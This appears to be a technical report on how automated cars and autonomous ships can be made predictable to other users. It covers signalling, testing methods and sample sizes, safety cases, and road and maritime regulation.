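A light can also show that a vehicle or ship is under automated control. Mercedes-Benz has received approval for turquoise lamps that mark automated driving, and China has drafted a national standard for marker lamps. For ships, Porathe suggests an all-round purple light at night and a letter "A" beside the ship's symbol on electronic charts.

The argument for marking automated vehicles is that people can then form a separate expectation for them. Suppose one car in ten is automated and yields 95% of the time, while human drivers yield 50% of the time. A pedestrian who can't tell them apart should expect a car to yield 54.5% of the time, and experiences 0.88 bits of surprise when an automated car does. The surprise would be only 0.07 bits if the pedestrian recognised the light marking the car as automated and knew how automated cars behave.

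That calculation assumes that automated cars behave alike. If one maker's cars yield 95% of the time and another's 60%, pedestrians who see the same turquoise light on both would learn an average that fits neither. A fleet update can also change how the cars behave while the light stays the same. Marking is most informative when makers have agreed on how marked cars will behave.

One argument against marking a vehicle as automated is that people may treat it differently. Some might exploit its caution, and Tran and colleagues cite field studies in which people honked at automated vehicles or harassed them. People's reactions are also hard to predict, since drivers who could identify the automated car in Scarì and colleagues' merging experiment responded in opposite ways.

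The dispute over marking automated vehicles matters less for robotaxis, which people can already recognize by their sensors, than for private cars that look ordinary and switch in and out of automated driving. A trial could compare marked and unmarked private cars with the same driving policy, and record what people predict the cars will do and how people behave around them. The case for marking is stronger at sea, where an officer usually has minutes to respond. If she knows that a ship may not understand a radio call, she could avoid wasting some of that time waiting for a reply.

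### Sharing intentions at sea and in the air

Ships can share their intended routes as well as who is steering. With route exchange, a ship uses AIS to send its next several waypoints to others within radio range. In a 2014 simulator study of the Humber Estuary, eleven British, Swedish and Danish professionals, including bridge officers and pilots, gave generally positive feedback on seeing one another's intended routes. In describing the study, Porathe doesn't report whether they predicted manoeuvres better.

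He illustrates the need with a collision in the English Channel. The ferry *St Germain*, bound from Dunkirk to Dover, was turning slowly to port to follow the edge of the traffic lanes before crossing them. The pilot of an approaching bulk carrier recognised the ferry on radar and assumed it would cross ahead on its usual route. He gave way with a series of small turns to starboard. Nobody on the ferry noticed them, it kept turning to port, and the ships collided. If the ferry had shared its planned route, the pilot would have seen that his assumption was wrong, and one large turn by the bulk carrier might have alerted the ferry's crew.

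Porathe also proposes a web page showing which vessels an autonomous ship has detected. An officer who sees the ship holding its course five miles away could then check whether her vessel is listed, instead of guessing from the ship's movement.

A shared route helps others only while the ship still plans to follow it. If an autonomous ship revised its route at random times, once every ten minutes on average, a route would have only a 14% chance of staying unchanged for 20 minutes, which is about how far ahead ships in the Norwegian tracks acted. With one revision an hour, the chance would be 72%. A developer could program the ship to keep to its published route unless safety required a change, and to announce any change before turning. The ship would save a little less fuel, and the duties in the COLREGs would still apply.

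Unlike a broadcast route, a radio call lets ships negotiate. But the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency has long warned officers that they may be talking to the wrong ship or misunderstand what they agree. Software can send a spoken message fairly easily, but understanding an unexpected reply is harder. A ship that can only transmit should make that clear.

Drones share less information about where they are going. Under the US Remote ID rule, most drones that must be registered broadcast an identity, position, altitude and speed at least once a second. Drones with the equipment built in also broadcast the control station's position and any emergency status. Someone with a suitable phone can identify a drone and extrapolate its path for a few seconds, but the message doesn't include its route. Crewed aircraft don't normally carry a receiver for these short-range signals. Even with one, a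 pilot flying at 100 knots towards a drone one kilometre away would have only about 20 seconds to avoid it. Remote ID is therefore more useful for finding a drone's operator than for predicting where the drone will go.

### When signals fail

A false signal can be worse than none, because people may act on it. If 3,000 cars each show "yielding" 200 times a day and one message in 100,000 is false, the fleet will show six false messages a day. This could happen if a backup controller takes over after the display has come on. Developers can reduce the risk by lighting the display only once the car is braking, and then preventing the driving policy from accelerating until the pedestrian is clear. An emergency may still force the car to do something else, so pedestrians need to keep watching it. Few researchers have studied such failures. Tran and colleagues classed only 14 publications as dealing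 with malfunctions, misleading signals and similar cases.

Signals that differ between makers cause errors even when every car works as designed. A green light could mean "I am going" or "you may go", which call for opposite responses. Pedestrians have to learn abstract light patterns, and someone who has learned one maker's pattern may misread another's. Text is easier to understand, but only for people who can read the language. Regulators can narrow the choice of signals. For example, a UN regulation already requires symbols that vehicles project onto the road to be white.

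When several people are nearby, each may think a message is meant for them. If a car shows "Walk" to a pedestrian on its left, a pedestrian on its right who has another lane to cross may also see it. "Stopping" is true for both, but neither can infer from it that the next lane is clear. An autonomous ship can cause the same confusion about who is being addressed if it calls "the vessel on my port bow" when two ships are there.

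Some people cannot receive these signals. A blind pedestrian can't see a light bar, a child may not be able to read a message, and many fishing boats and pleasure craft are not part of any route-exchange system. Pianini and Tomforde (2024) note in *Towards adaptive trajectories for mixed autonomous and human-operated ships* that ships have no central authority and that their communication equipment varies widely in range and performance. A ship that has sent its route should still turn early and clearly, because a kayaker may have no other way to tell where it is going.

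Developers may also aim their signals at the wrong road users. Of the publications that Tran and colleagues reviewed, 424 dealt with pedestrians and only 73 with drivers. Yet front-to-rear crashes are the largest group of crashes that Waymo still has to reduce. A driver behind the car cannot see a display on the front of it, and ordinary brake lights don't show how hard the car is braking or why.

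## Testing a learned system among other users

A display or an early turn makes a machine easier to foresee only if the people around it respond as the developer assumed. To check that, the developer has to test the whole system among other users, and it is safest to do so in stages. The usual order is to choose scenarios, simulate them, bring people into the simulator, move to a test track or sheltered water, and then hold trials in public. The draft UN regulation on automated driving, No. 185, also asks for several kinds of evidence. Manufacturers must demonstrate their systems through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, as UN News (2026) reports. (The regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026).)

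### Choosing scenarios and stating coverage

A scenario specifies a place, the road users or ships in it, and how they are moving at the start. Coverage is how completely a set of scenarios represents the conditions in the operational design domain. Suppose a developer describes street encounters by five kinds of weather, four light levels, six kinds of road user, five manoeuvres and three speeds, which makes 1,800 combinations. Fewer than 50 well-chosen runs can include every pair of values, such as rain with a cyclist, but they would miss many combinations of three, such as rain, dusk and a cyclist. A claim of "100% coverage" means little unless the developers say what they counted.

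Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes the draft regulation's requirements in its blog post *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. The manufacturer must state the methods, metrics and targets it used to decide that coverage was reasonable. Its scenarios must include ordinary driving, situations that need prompt action to avoid a crash, and faults in the vehicle. Assessors then judge the combined coverage of virtual, track and real-world tests, so a manufacturer may be able to fill a gap in track testing with simulation, but adding simulated pedestrians can't fill a gap in its evidence about real ones.

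Draft guidance to the regulation suggests judging coverage by the operating environment, the system's driving skills, the types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road. No single item is enough, according to a footnote reported by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. None of the four describes what other users expect, so a scenario for testing predictability also needs to specify who is watching, what they can see, what they expect and when they have to act. Situations that people classify differently are worth including, such as the offset encounter in which half of Kemp's trained mariners turned to starboard and half to port. Clement and colleagues propose testing an autonomous vessel against one ship first, then using descriptions of real encounters between several ships, including some where people could interpret the COLREGs in more than one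 way.

The Dutch research organisation TNO (2024) notes that risk depends on both how often a scenario occurs and how much harm results if the system mishandles it. A developer can compare the mix of weather, roads and traffic in its scenarios with the mix in the city where its cars will run. Developers can get these frequencies from recordings, but recordings contain few examples of the rarest scenes. *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), from DGITM in the French transport ministry, therefore also gives weight to methods for generating scenarios and to feedback from vehicles in service.

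### Why simulated traffic must react

The easiest way to simulate other traffic is to replay a recording, in which every car or ship follows its original path whatever the system under test does. If an automated car stops where the recorded driver kept going, the replayed car behind hits it, and the simulator registers a crash that a real driver would probably have avoided. Replay can also hide danger. The policy in the earlier example that learned to cross ahead of other ships would pass every such test, because a replayed ship never reacts.

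The 2025 model of ships on open water by Krasowski and colleagues provides traffic that reacts. Each simulated ship has a route to follow and checks every second whether one of the COLREGs' main encounter rules applies. Once a duty to give way has lasted for a set reaction time, the software replaces the route with waypoints for the manoeuvre:

- In a head-on meeting, the ship turns about 46 degrees to starboard. When a collision is no longer possible, it sails parallel to the line that joined the two ships at the start, until the other ship is two ship lengths behind.
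- In a crossing, it turns at least 45 degrees to starboard and passes astern of the other ship.
- When overtaking, it turns at least 15 degrees, towards the side that won't bring the two ships closer together.
- When it has to stand on, it steers for a point far ahead on its current heading.

A model predictive controller then predicts 90 seconds ahead and calculates turns and speed changes that a ship of that type can physically make.

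Krasowski and colleagues tested the model in 4,049 critical encounters, with a 175-metre container ship and a 305-metre tanker. In 2,000 of the encounters, both ships followed the model, and none collided. Another 2,000 had the same starting positions, but one ship kept to a fixed path, and 2.8% of runs with the container ship and 4.1% with the tanker ended in a collision. In all of these collisions, the ship following the model was required to hold its course and did so, but the other ship never gave way. The last 49 were the recorded US encounters that Krasowski and Althoff had used, and none ended in a collision.

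These results show that the choice of traffic can strongly affect a test. A collision-avoidance system tested among ships that never react may be blamed for collisions that an officer on the other ship would have prevented. If the other ships always follow the rules, the same system may look safe because they compensate for its mistakes. Developers should test with both kinds of traffic and report the results separately.

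The checks covered collisions, compliance with the rules and whether ships reached their goals, but not how the model's manoeuvres compared with those of officers in the same encounters. The model also leaves out wind, waves and last-minute avoiding action. But its turning angles and distances are explicit settings, so a tester could adjust them to match ship tracks from a particular strait and vary them from ship to ship.

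Even these ships assume that the other ship will keep its course and speed, and they respond to a bizarre turn as quickly as to an ordinary one, so they can't be surprised in the way an officer can. A test of predictability needs simulated users that have expectations and respond more slowly when those expectations are wrong. Suppose a simulated driver brakes after one second when the car ahead stops for a red light, but after two seconds when it stops for no visible reason. In the earlier example of hard braking, the driver behind had about 1.2 seconds to react, so this simulated driver would avoid a crash at the light but not at the unexplained stop. The two delays have to come from experiments with people, because the simulator can't supply them.

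A simulator must also provide the kind of input the system uses. A separate planning program can work from a list of positions, but an end-to-end system, in which one model does everything from perception to decision, needs realistic sensor data. In an October 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan told the UN working group that such systems raise reproducibility problems and make it hard to find the cause of an accident. A tester who can't reproduce a strange manoeuvre will struggle to show that a repair has removed it.

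### Searching for failures automatically

Random scenarios are an inefficient way to find rare failures. If a system fails in one in 10,000 possible encounters, a tester who runs 10,000 random ones has a 37% chance of missing the failure. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (Torben et al., 2023) presents a method that uses the results so far to choose the next simulation.

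They score each requirement with the same kind of temporal logic that Müller and colleagues used. If two ships must stay 500 metres apart and their closest distance is 620 metres, the score is 120. A negative score means a failure. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then estimates the score of each untested encounter from the scores of similar ones, and how uncertain that estimate is.

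Suppose one untested encounter has an estimated score of 200 with a standard deviation of 20, and another has an estimate of 300 with a standard deviation of 150. Subtracting two standard deviations gives 160 for the first and 0 for the second. The tester should therefore run the second encounter, even though its estimate is better, because its greater uncertainty makes a lower score plausible. The tester then uses the result to update the estimates for similar encounters. The search stops when it finds a failure, or when the model gives a high enough probability that the score is positive everywhere.

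Torben and colleagues tried the method on the collision-avoidance system of a small, fast vessel. Their requirements covered keeping safe distances, completing the mission and complying with the COLREGs. The search found failures that would have been hard to find by hand or by running every combination.

The method depends on similar encounters having similar scores. This may not hold near a boundary where a learned policy switches from holding its course to turning, so the search can miss a narrow band of failures there. The results also do not give a failure rate. Finding 50 failures in 1,000 runs does not mean that the system fails 5% of the time, because the search is designed to select difficult encounters.

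A tester can also search for surprising manoeuvres instead of collisions, by scoring each manoeuvre with the probability that a forecasting model assigned to it. The lowest-scoring manoeuvres may be harmless, but they are good candidates to show to people.

### People who don't know the plan

Participants in an experiment should know only as much about the system as they would on the road. If the experimenter tells a pedestrian that the car will yield, she can predict this correctly just by remembering the briefing. The merging experiment by Scarì and colleagues avoided this problem because the drivers believed they were always driving against another person. In a ship simulator, an instructor could steer some of the other ships and software could steer the rest, without the officer being told which is which. The ships steered by the instructor provide a baseline, because some encounters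 are surprising whoever is in control.

Each person can meet a system for the first time only once, so an experiment in which 20 people each do 40 merges yields 800 merges but only 20 first encounters. Later encounters show how quickly people learn what to expect. To rehearse a fleet update on a small scale, a developer can replace the policy with its next version halfway through a session, without telling the participants, and see whether people who have learned the old behaviour do worse than newcomers.

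Some experiments don't brief participants at all. For *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher and colleagues (2016) hid a driver inside a car-seat costume so that the car looked empty, then had it drive past people at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. The 67 participants mostly dealt with the car smoothly, but had trouble when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out. This method captures natural reactions while a person can still brake. Because a person was driving, though, the results show how people treat a car that seems to have no driver, not whether they would predict what a particular learned policy would do.

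Clement and colleagues recommend combining interviews and focus groups with measurements, and moving from simulations to real-world observation. Interviews can reveal why an officer misread another ship, which her own ship's track does not show. They are less reliable for establishing when she understood what the other ship was doing, because she already knows how the encounter ended when she is interviewed.

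### Representative participants

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the European Commission's April proposal for draft guidance to the UN regulation, which covers who should take part in tests. Under the proposal, test users should reflect the range of behaviour, skills and characteristics of the system's likely users, and should not all be engineers. The tests should also capture a broad enough range of other road users' real-world behaviour and characteristics relevant to the operational design domain.

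The proposal encourages manufacturers to provide calculations showing how they chose the number of participants and what they assumed. A separate proposal, on tests of the fallback response, replaced references to user numbers and statistical methods with a request that manufacturers justify their number of scenarios. The wording isn't final, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for possible adoption. The guidance is meant to explain the regulation without adding obligations.

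A manufacturer could decide how many people to test based on how common a misreading it wants to detect. If one person in 20 misreads a car's signal, a test with 45 people has a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If nobody in the test misreads it, 59 people are enough to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the population would, and 299 are enough to show that fewer than 1% would. Each person counts only once, so a manufacturer can't reach 299 by showing 30 people ten clips each.

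The calculation also assumes that participants were drawn at random from the people who will meet the car. Several of the experiments described earlier relied on students or young adults. Adding more students would make their results more precise but would not show how an eight-year-old or someone with poor sight would interpret the car. A manufacturer that wants to make a claim about children needs to test enough of them to support that claim from their results alone.

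### Test tracks and sheltered water

On a track, a developer can check whether real sensors and brakes behave as they did in simulation. A car that brakes smoothly in simulation may dip its nose and jerk to a halt in reality, which changes what a pedestrian sees. Testers can repeat the same approach many times and measure when the car visibly begins to slow. For dangerous scenes they use dummies, which can't react as a surprised person would, and volunteers near a test car know that someone has planned for their safety. Track tests can therefore show whether a movement or signal is visible in time, but they provide weaker evidence of what people would do on an ordinary street.

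At sea, developers often test with small boats in sheltered water, which distorts timing. Under naval architects' scaling rule for ship models, times shrink with the square root of length. A seven-metre boat standing in for a 175-metre ship is 25 times shorter, so it should manoeuvre five times faster, and an encounter that would take ten minutes with the ship takes two with the boat. An officer watching the test has much less time to form an expectation, and a turn that would look slow on a large ship may be obvious on a small boat. Testers can correct the recorded tracks for scale, but the officer still sees the encounter at the faster pace.

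### Trials in public

Only a public trial includes people who are there for their own reasons and may never have heard of the system. Their behaviour depends on the place. The CityMobil2 project demonstrated automated vehicles in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. In 22 hours of video, pedestrians and cyclists left the vehicles as much space as they could, but risky behaviour was more likely where the street layout didn't let people and vehicles keep apart. Researchers running a trial on a wide boulevard could easily miss that behaviour.

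A safety driver makes a trial safer but can prevent the developer from seeing how an encounter would have unfolded without her. If she brakes before a pedestrian notices anything odd, the recording shows an uneventful crossing. The developer should continue each such encounter in simulation to estimate what the system would have done and how the pedestrian might have reacted. A visible person at the wheel can also lead pedestrians to expect human driving. Testing without a safety driver avoids this effect, but the developer would have to do so before it had finished collecting evidence.

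The recordings show what people did but not what they expected. A pedestrian who waits may have expected the car not to stop, or may have been looking at her phone. Researchers can interview some people just after they cross. They can also show other people clips of the same encounters and ask them to predict what happens next.

### How many encounters are enough?

Suppose a company wants to show that dangerous surprises occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters. It first has to define them, for instance as actions that observers thought unlikely and that forced someone to brake hard or swerve. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent encounters without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% when *p* is 1 in 100,000:

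*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p* = 300,000

At 30 encounters an hour, a car would need 10,000 hours to have 300,000 encounters. Fifty cars driving eight hours a day could do it in 25 days. A ship that has two close encounters a day would need about 410 years, so an owner of a few autonomous ships can't establish such a rate from trials at sea.

If even one dangerous surprise occurs, the 300,000 encounters no longer support the claim. The company can allow for a few surprises if it sets a longer test length before the test begins.

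| Dangerous surprises allowed | Encounters needed | Hours at 30 an hour | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 10,000 | 37% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 15,800 | 53% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 21,000 | 65% |
| 3 | 775,000 | 25,800 | 74% |

A system with a true rate of 1 in 300,000 is three times better than required but would fail the shortest test 63% of the time. A company confident in its system should therefore want the longer test.

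These figures assume that encounters are independent, which they rarely are. Thirty encounters in one hour may all happen at the same junction in the same low sun. If the encounters come in groups of 30 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, a standard correction from survey statistics reduces 300,000 encounters to the equivalent of about 77,000 independent encounters. The figures also assume that the company detects every dangerous surprise. If it detects only half, it needs twice as many encounters.

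The overall rate may also be a poor guide to the rate for a minority of road users. If cyclists make up 2% of the encounters, the company has 6,000 encounters with them. Even if none involved a dangerous surprise, the company can claim only that the rate for cyclists is below 1 in 2,000.

Near misses are more common than crashes, so a company can learn about them sooner. The European Commission tested possible warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a US driving study, according to another paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, a measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank the crash as riskier about 88% of the time. But closeness is an imperfect measure of surprise, because two drivers may agree to pass very close to each other, and a vehicle that stops for no clear reason doesn't cause a near miss if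 the road behind it is empty.

Simulation can easily supply large numbers of encounters. Krasowski and colleagues needed about 0.34 seconds of computing for each simulated second with six ships. At that speed, a hundred computers could run 300,000 encounters of 20 minutes each in about two weeks. If none contained a dangerous surprise, the developer would have good evidence about simulated officers, but would still need to show that real officers respond the same way.

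### What survives retraining

A developer who retrains the policy can still use much of the test programme, because the scenarios, the traffic model and the records of what people expect do not depend on the old policy. The results of encounters with the old policy apply to the new one only where both behave in the same way.

The developer can estimate how much has changed by running both versions on the same scenes. Let *d* be the share of encounters in which another user could notice a difference, and *q* the chance of a dangerous surprise in those encounters. Then

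new rate ≤ old rate + *dq*

Suppose the old tests showed a rate below 1 in 100,000, and the new version behaves differently in 1% of encounters. To keep the added risk below another 1 in 100,000, *q* must be below 1 in 1,000. Showing that takes about 3,000 of the changed encounters without a dangerous surprise. In ordinary traffic, the company would have to sit through 300,000 encounters to collect them, as many as in the original test. The saving comes from knowing which encounters have changed, because the company can then stage them in simulation, with people or on a track. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so the two together have at least 90%.)

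This calculation works poorly if small differences add up. A car that brakes slightly earlier at each junction may soon be in different traffic from the old version, so the two runs can no longer be compared moment by moment. The calculation also depends on other users not having changed. By the time of the update, many will have grown used to the old version, so some participants in the new tests should already know the system.

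### How tests can mislead

Developers can train a policy on any scenario they know. If the policy passes 99% of the known scenarios but only 93% of new ones drawn from the same source, the gap suggests that training has fitted it to the known scenarios. The draft UN guidance lets assessors choose their own scenarios for confirmatory tests. They can base these on the system's description and safety claims, and place them inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An assessor should keep some scenarios secret and replace them after use, because a developer who learns which ones the system failed will train on those next.

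Simulated people may also cope with a system's behaviour better than real people would. Suppose every simulated driver reacts within a second, while one real driver in a hundred needs 2.5 seconds. A stop that leaves 1.2 seconds to react will then cause no crashes in simulation, however many times the developer runs it. Official driver models can also react too early. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, includes two models of a competent and careful driver. In simulations of near-crashes where another car cut in, one model generally responded later than people did and the other much earlier. A developer should vary the simulated reaction times and report how slow they can be before the system fails the test.

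A system can pass on average even when one kind of vehicle does badly. When all the ships followed the model of Krasowski and colleagues, the container ship complied with all the tested rules in 95% of cases and the tanker in 83%. The tanker had trouble giving way in crossings, which is not apparent from the average of 89%. When the researchers allowed 15 more seconds for the manoeuvre in the compliance check, the tanker's figure rose to 92%, although its tracks had not changed. The allowance is reasonable for a ship that turns slowly, but it gives an officer on the other ship no extra time. The developer should therefore base the limit on how long that officer can safely wait, and set it before seeing the results.

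## Making the safety case and getting approval

Test results help a developer get approval only if the developer states what they are meant to show. A safety case does this with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim is usually about harm. To show that the system is also predictable, the developer needs a separate claim, because a system that surprises people may still have a low crash rate if they react well.

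### Arguing that other users can anticipate a system

Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis in Leeds. It needs a claim specific enough to test, unlike "our cars drive predictably". It could claim that before pedestrians have to decide whether to step onto a zebra crossing on a 30 mph road in Leeds, they can tell whether a car running software version 7 will stop. The company then divides this claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence.

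| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | An assessor's doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company knows what local pedestrians expect | Residents predicted what human drivers would do in clips from Leeds | The residents resemble the people who use the crossings | Did any children take part? |
| The car rarely fails to stop for a waiting pedestrian | 3,000 staged approaches without a failure | The approaches had the same mix of light and weather as the city | Had the company trained the car on these approaches? |
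| Pedestrians rarely mistake a car that won't stop for one that will | 299 people each saw one clip of a car failing to stop, and none expected it to stop | People judge a clip as they would judge a real car | Would someone looking after a toddler notice in time? |
| The results apply to the cars in service | Records of the software and sensors used in each test | Nothing that affects the car's behaviour has changed since | Did the test cars have newer brakes? |

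The second row shows with 95% confidence that the car fails to stop in fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches. The third shows, also with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 100 pedestrians would misread the car. A dangerous surprise occurs only when the car fails to stop and the pedestrian misreads it, so the company might multiply the two figures and claim that dangerous surprises occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 approaches.

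That multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Suppose 2% of approaches happen in rain at dusk, and both failures occur only in those conditions. The car fails to stop in 5% of these approaches, and half of pedestrians misread it. Overall, the car then fails to stop in 1 in 1,000 approaches and is misread in 1 in 100, which are exactly the limits the company claimed. But 1 in 2,000 approaches is dangerous, 50 times the company's figure. The assessor should ask how often people misread the car in the conditions where it fails, and the company can find out by filming new clips in the rain at dusk.

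Assurance specialists call doubts like these "defeaters". Some are about the evidence itself, such as the fact that the 299 people all worked for the company. Others are about what follows from the evidence, since people who predict well from a chair may do worse at the kerb. The developer should record each doubt and either answer it with evidence, narrow the claim or mark the doubt as unresolved. If the company has no evidence about children, it can remove them from the claim, but the authority then has to decide whether to let the cars drive past schools.

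A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and that this assumption undermined the search for hazards. A developer whose cars have driven millions of miles without a serious crash might likewise assume that the cars are predictable, and search less carefully for ways they could surprise people.

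### What the standards contribute

Several standards help developers build a safety case for road vehicles. They cover different causes of the same problem, such as a car braking hard for a plastic bag and surprising the driver behind.

If a faulty brake controller caused the stop, ISO 26262 applies. If every part worked as designed but the software mistook the bag for a solid object, ISO 21448, published in 2022, applies. That standard covers hazards caused by the limits of a function rather than by faults, and misuse that developers can reasonably foresee. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer tries to discover the unknown hazardous scenarios and then make the known ones safe.

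ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the learned part of the system. It helps developers set safety requirements for a model, choose data that can meet them, and argue that the trained model meets them. In the plastic bag example, an assessor could ask how many bags the training data contained and in what light they appeared. The document is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue before experts agree on a full standard.

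ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of a whole automated driving system at Levels 3 and 4. It replaced an ISO technical report from 2020. Covering the whole system matters because a model that meets its own requirements can still behave in surprising ways when combined with a planner and a backup controller.

UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) is a standard for the safety case itself. It lists topics the case must address, including interactions with people outside the vehicle, and common mistakes in arguing about those topics. Because it does not prescribe particular tests or set pass marks, a developer could follow it carefully and still choose a weak measure of predictability. None of these standards specifies what share of drivers must be able to foresee a stop, so the developer has to propose a figure and defend it.

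### The UN rules for automated driving

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two texts on automated driving on 24 June 2026. One is a UN regulation under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement to which the United States is a party.

Reports differ on when the first will take effect. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said this was expected in about a month. But the objection period in the United Nations notice mentioned earlier ends on 30 January 2027, so the regulation will probably take effect then. It will not apply on that date in countries that object or give notice that they will not yet apply it. The notice still has the number 185 in square brackets. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the drafters inserted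 it in June to replace earlier placeholders.

The global technical regulation does not automatically take effect in any country. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it can't. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no US authority would issue a European-style approval. China is basing a national regulation on the draft and adding more detailed provisions, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

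The UN regulation covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. A manufacturer must show that its driving system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". It also needs an audited safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities for keeping the driving system safe from design to retirement. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the texts rely more on this management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. Two manufacturers could therefore get approval with quite different evidence about how pedestrians understand their cars.

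The comparison with a careful driver covers predictability to some extent, because careful drivers avoid surprising people, but manufacturers may make it in different ways. The UK proposed guidance in May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), under which each manufacturer should explain its approach. A manufacturer could compare its system with a model of a reference driver, or assess whether the system shows the behaviour expected of a careful driver. If the model only calculates when a careful driver would brake, a car that avoids every crash but drifts about in its lane could still pass.

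The EU's existing rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, are more specific about traffic. They require a system to adapt to surrounding traffic, for instance by avoiding disruption to the flow, and to show anticipatory behaviour towards other road users. The anticipation requirement concerns how well the car predicts other people, not how well they can predict the car. The duty to avoid disruption comes closer to predictability, since a car that stops for a plastic bag disrupts the traffic behind it, though a car can also surprise a pedestrian without delaying anyone.

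The draft global regulation also included a statement on the use of artificial intelligence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a paper on clarifying that statement, submitted in December 2025 by CLEPA, which represents parts suppliers, and OICA, which represents vehicle manufacturers. The main duties apply to the whole driving system, so a manufacturer can't avoid them by hand-coding its driving policy, or meet them by showing only that its neural network performs well.

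### Britain's ten draft principles

Type approval is only the first step in Britain. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle also needs authorisation to drive itself, and the Secretary of State for Transport must have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles when deciding whether it can travel safely. In the Department for Transport's consultation draft of June 2026, self-driving vehicles should:

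1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt their driving to road and weather conditions;
5. behave in a predictable manner;
6. improve road safety for everyone;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
8. interact safely with emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within their design limits;
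10. take account of the territory where they operate.

The fifth principle makes predictability to other people an explicit consideration in approval and also covers signalling intentions clearly. Respondents to the earlier call for evidence had listed "predictable driving", smooth braking and smooth cornering among the habits of a careful and competent driver.

The fourth principle includes keeping safe margins when road or weather conditions change. The third is more likely to conflict with the fifth. If a car detects a cyclist whom the driver behind can't see, it should slow down early, but that driver won't know why it is braking. The Department for Transport accepts that some automated driving "may look and feel different" and that this may create risks in mixed traffic. A company could show in its safety case that the car slows gently enough for the driver behind to respond without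 knowing the reason.

The Department proposes to judge vehicles mainly by their behaviour. It considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided that small early fleets would not produce enough data to show whether they had met it. Judging behaviour favours predictability, because an assessor can observe confusing behaviour long before it affects a collision rate. However, two assessors may disagree about what counts as predictable.

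Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, and the Department expects the adapted version to support authorisation. The Dutch approval authority is considering a related benchmark for automated lane keeping, which would compare the system with a driver skilled enough to begin training as an examiner. Expert judgement should catch much odd driving. But an examiner in the passenger seat knows what the car is approaching, and may find a manoeuvre reasonable even if it puzzles someone at the kerb. Some of the assessment should therefore take place outside the car.

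The standard is also in dispute. The Department proposes that automated vehicles be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported that standard and 39% opposed it. Some critics wanted automated vehicles to do better than careful people. Manufacturers replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard. For predictability, a fairly simple higher standard could require that pedestrians foresee the car's next move more often than a careful driver's, although a very cautious car might meet it by never going first.

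The draft leaves out explainability, which the Department believes other parts of the regulatory system should handle. That separation makes sense, because an engineer's explanation after an incident doesn't help the pedestrian beforehand. But it also means the principles don't require a company to understand why its learned policy is predictable. A policy that people find easy to anticipate in every test might change abruptly in a new situation, and an assessor would have to look for that risk elsewhere in the safety case.

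### The code for autonomous ships

At sea, approval normally comes from the flag state, the country where a ship is registered. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* describes how a flag state can approve an autonomous cargo ship. The Code is voluntary for now and does not apply to warships or high-speed cargo craft.

The owner begins with a concept of operations, a document describing what the ship will do and how people will supervise it. The flag state reviews the preliminary design, the owner tests the ship, and the flag state then decides on final approval. During testing, a provisional certificate can let the ship operate in a specified area for a limited period. The ship must have a defined operational envelope, which is the set of conditions in which the ship as a whole can work safely. It must also have a prepared fallback state for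 when it leaves that envelope. A human master remains responsible but may be ashore if nobody is aboard.

Under the Code, the navigation system must have a way of acting in accordance with the COLREGs. It should make timely changes of course or speed within safe limits, base its action on an assessment of the risk, and avoid creating another situation with intolerable risk. The last requirement would discourage a turn that avoids one ship by crossing in front of another. The Code sets no distance or time for "timely", so systems could still give way at ranges as different as those of AIM and SHIPMAN.

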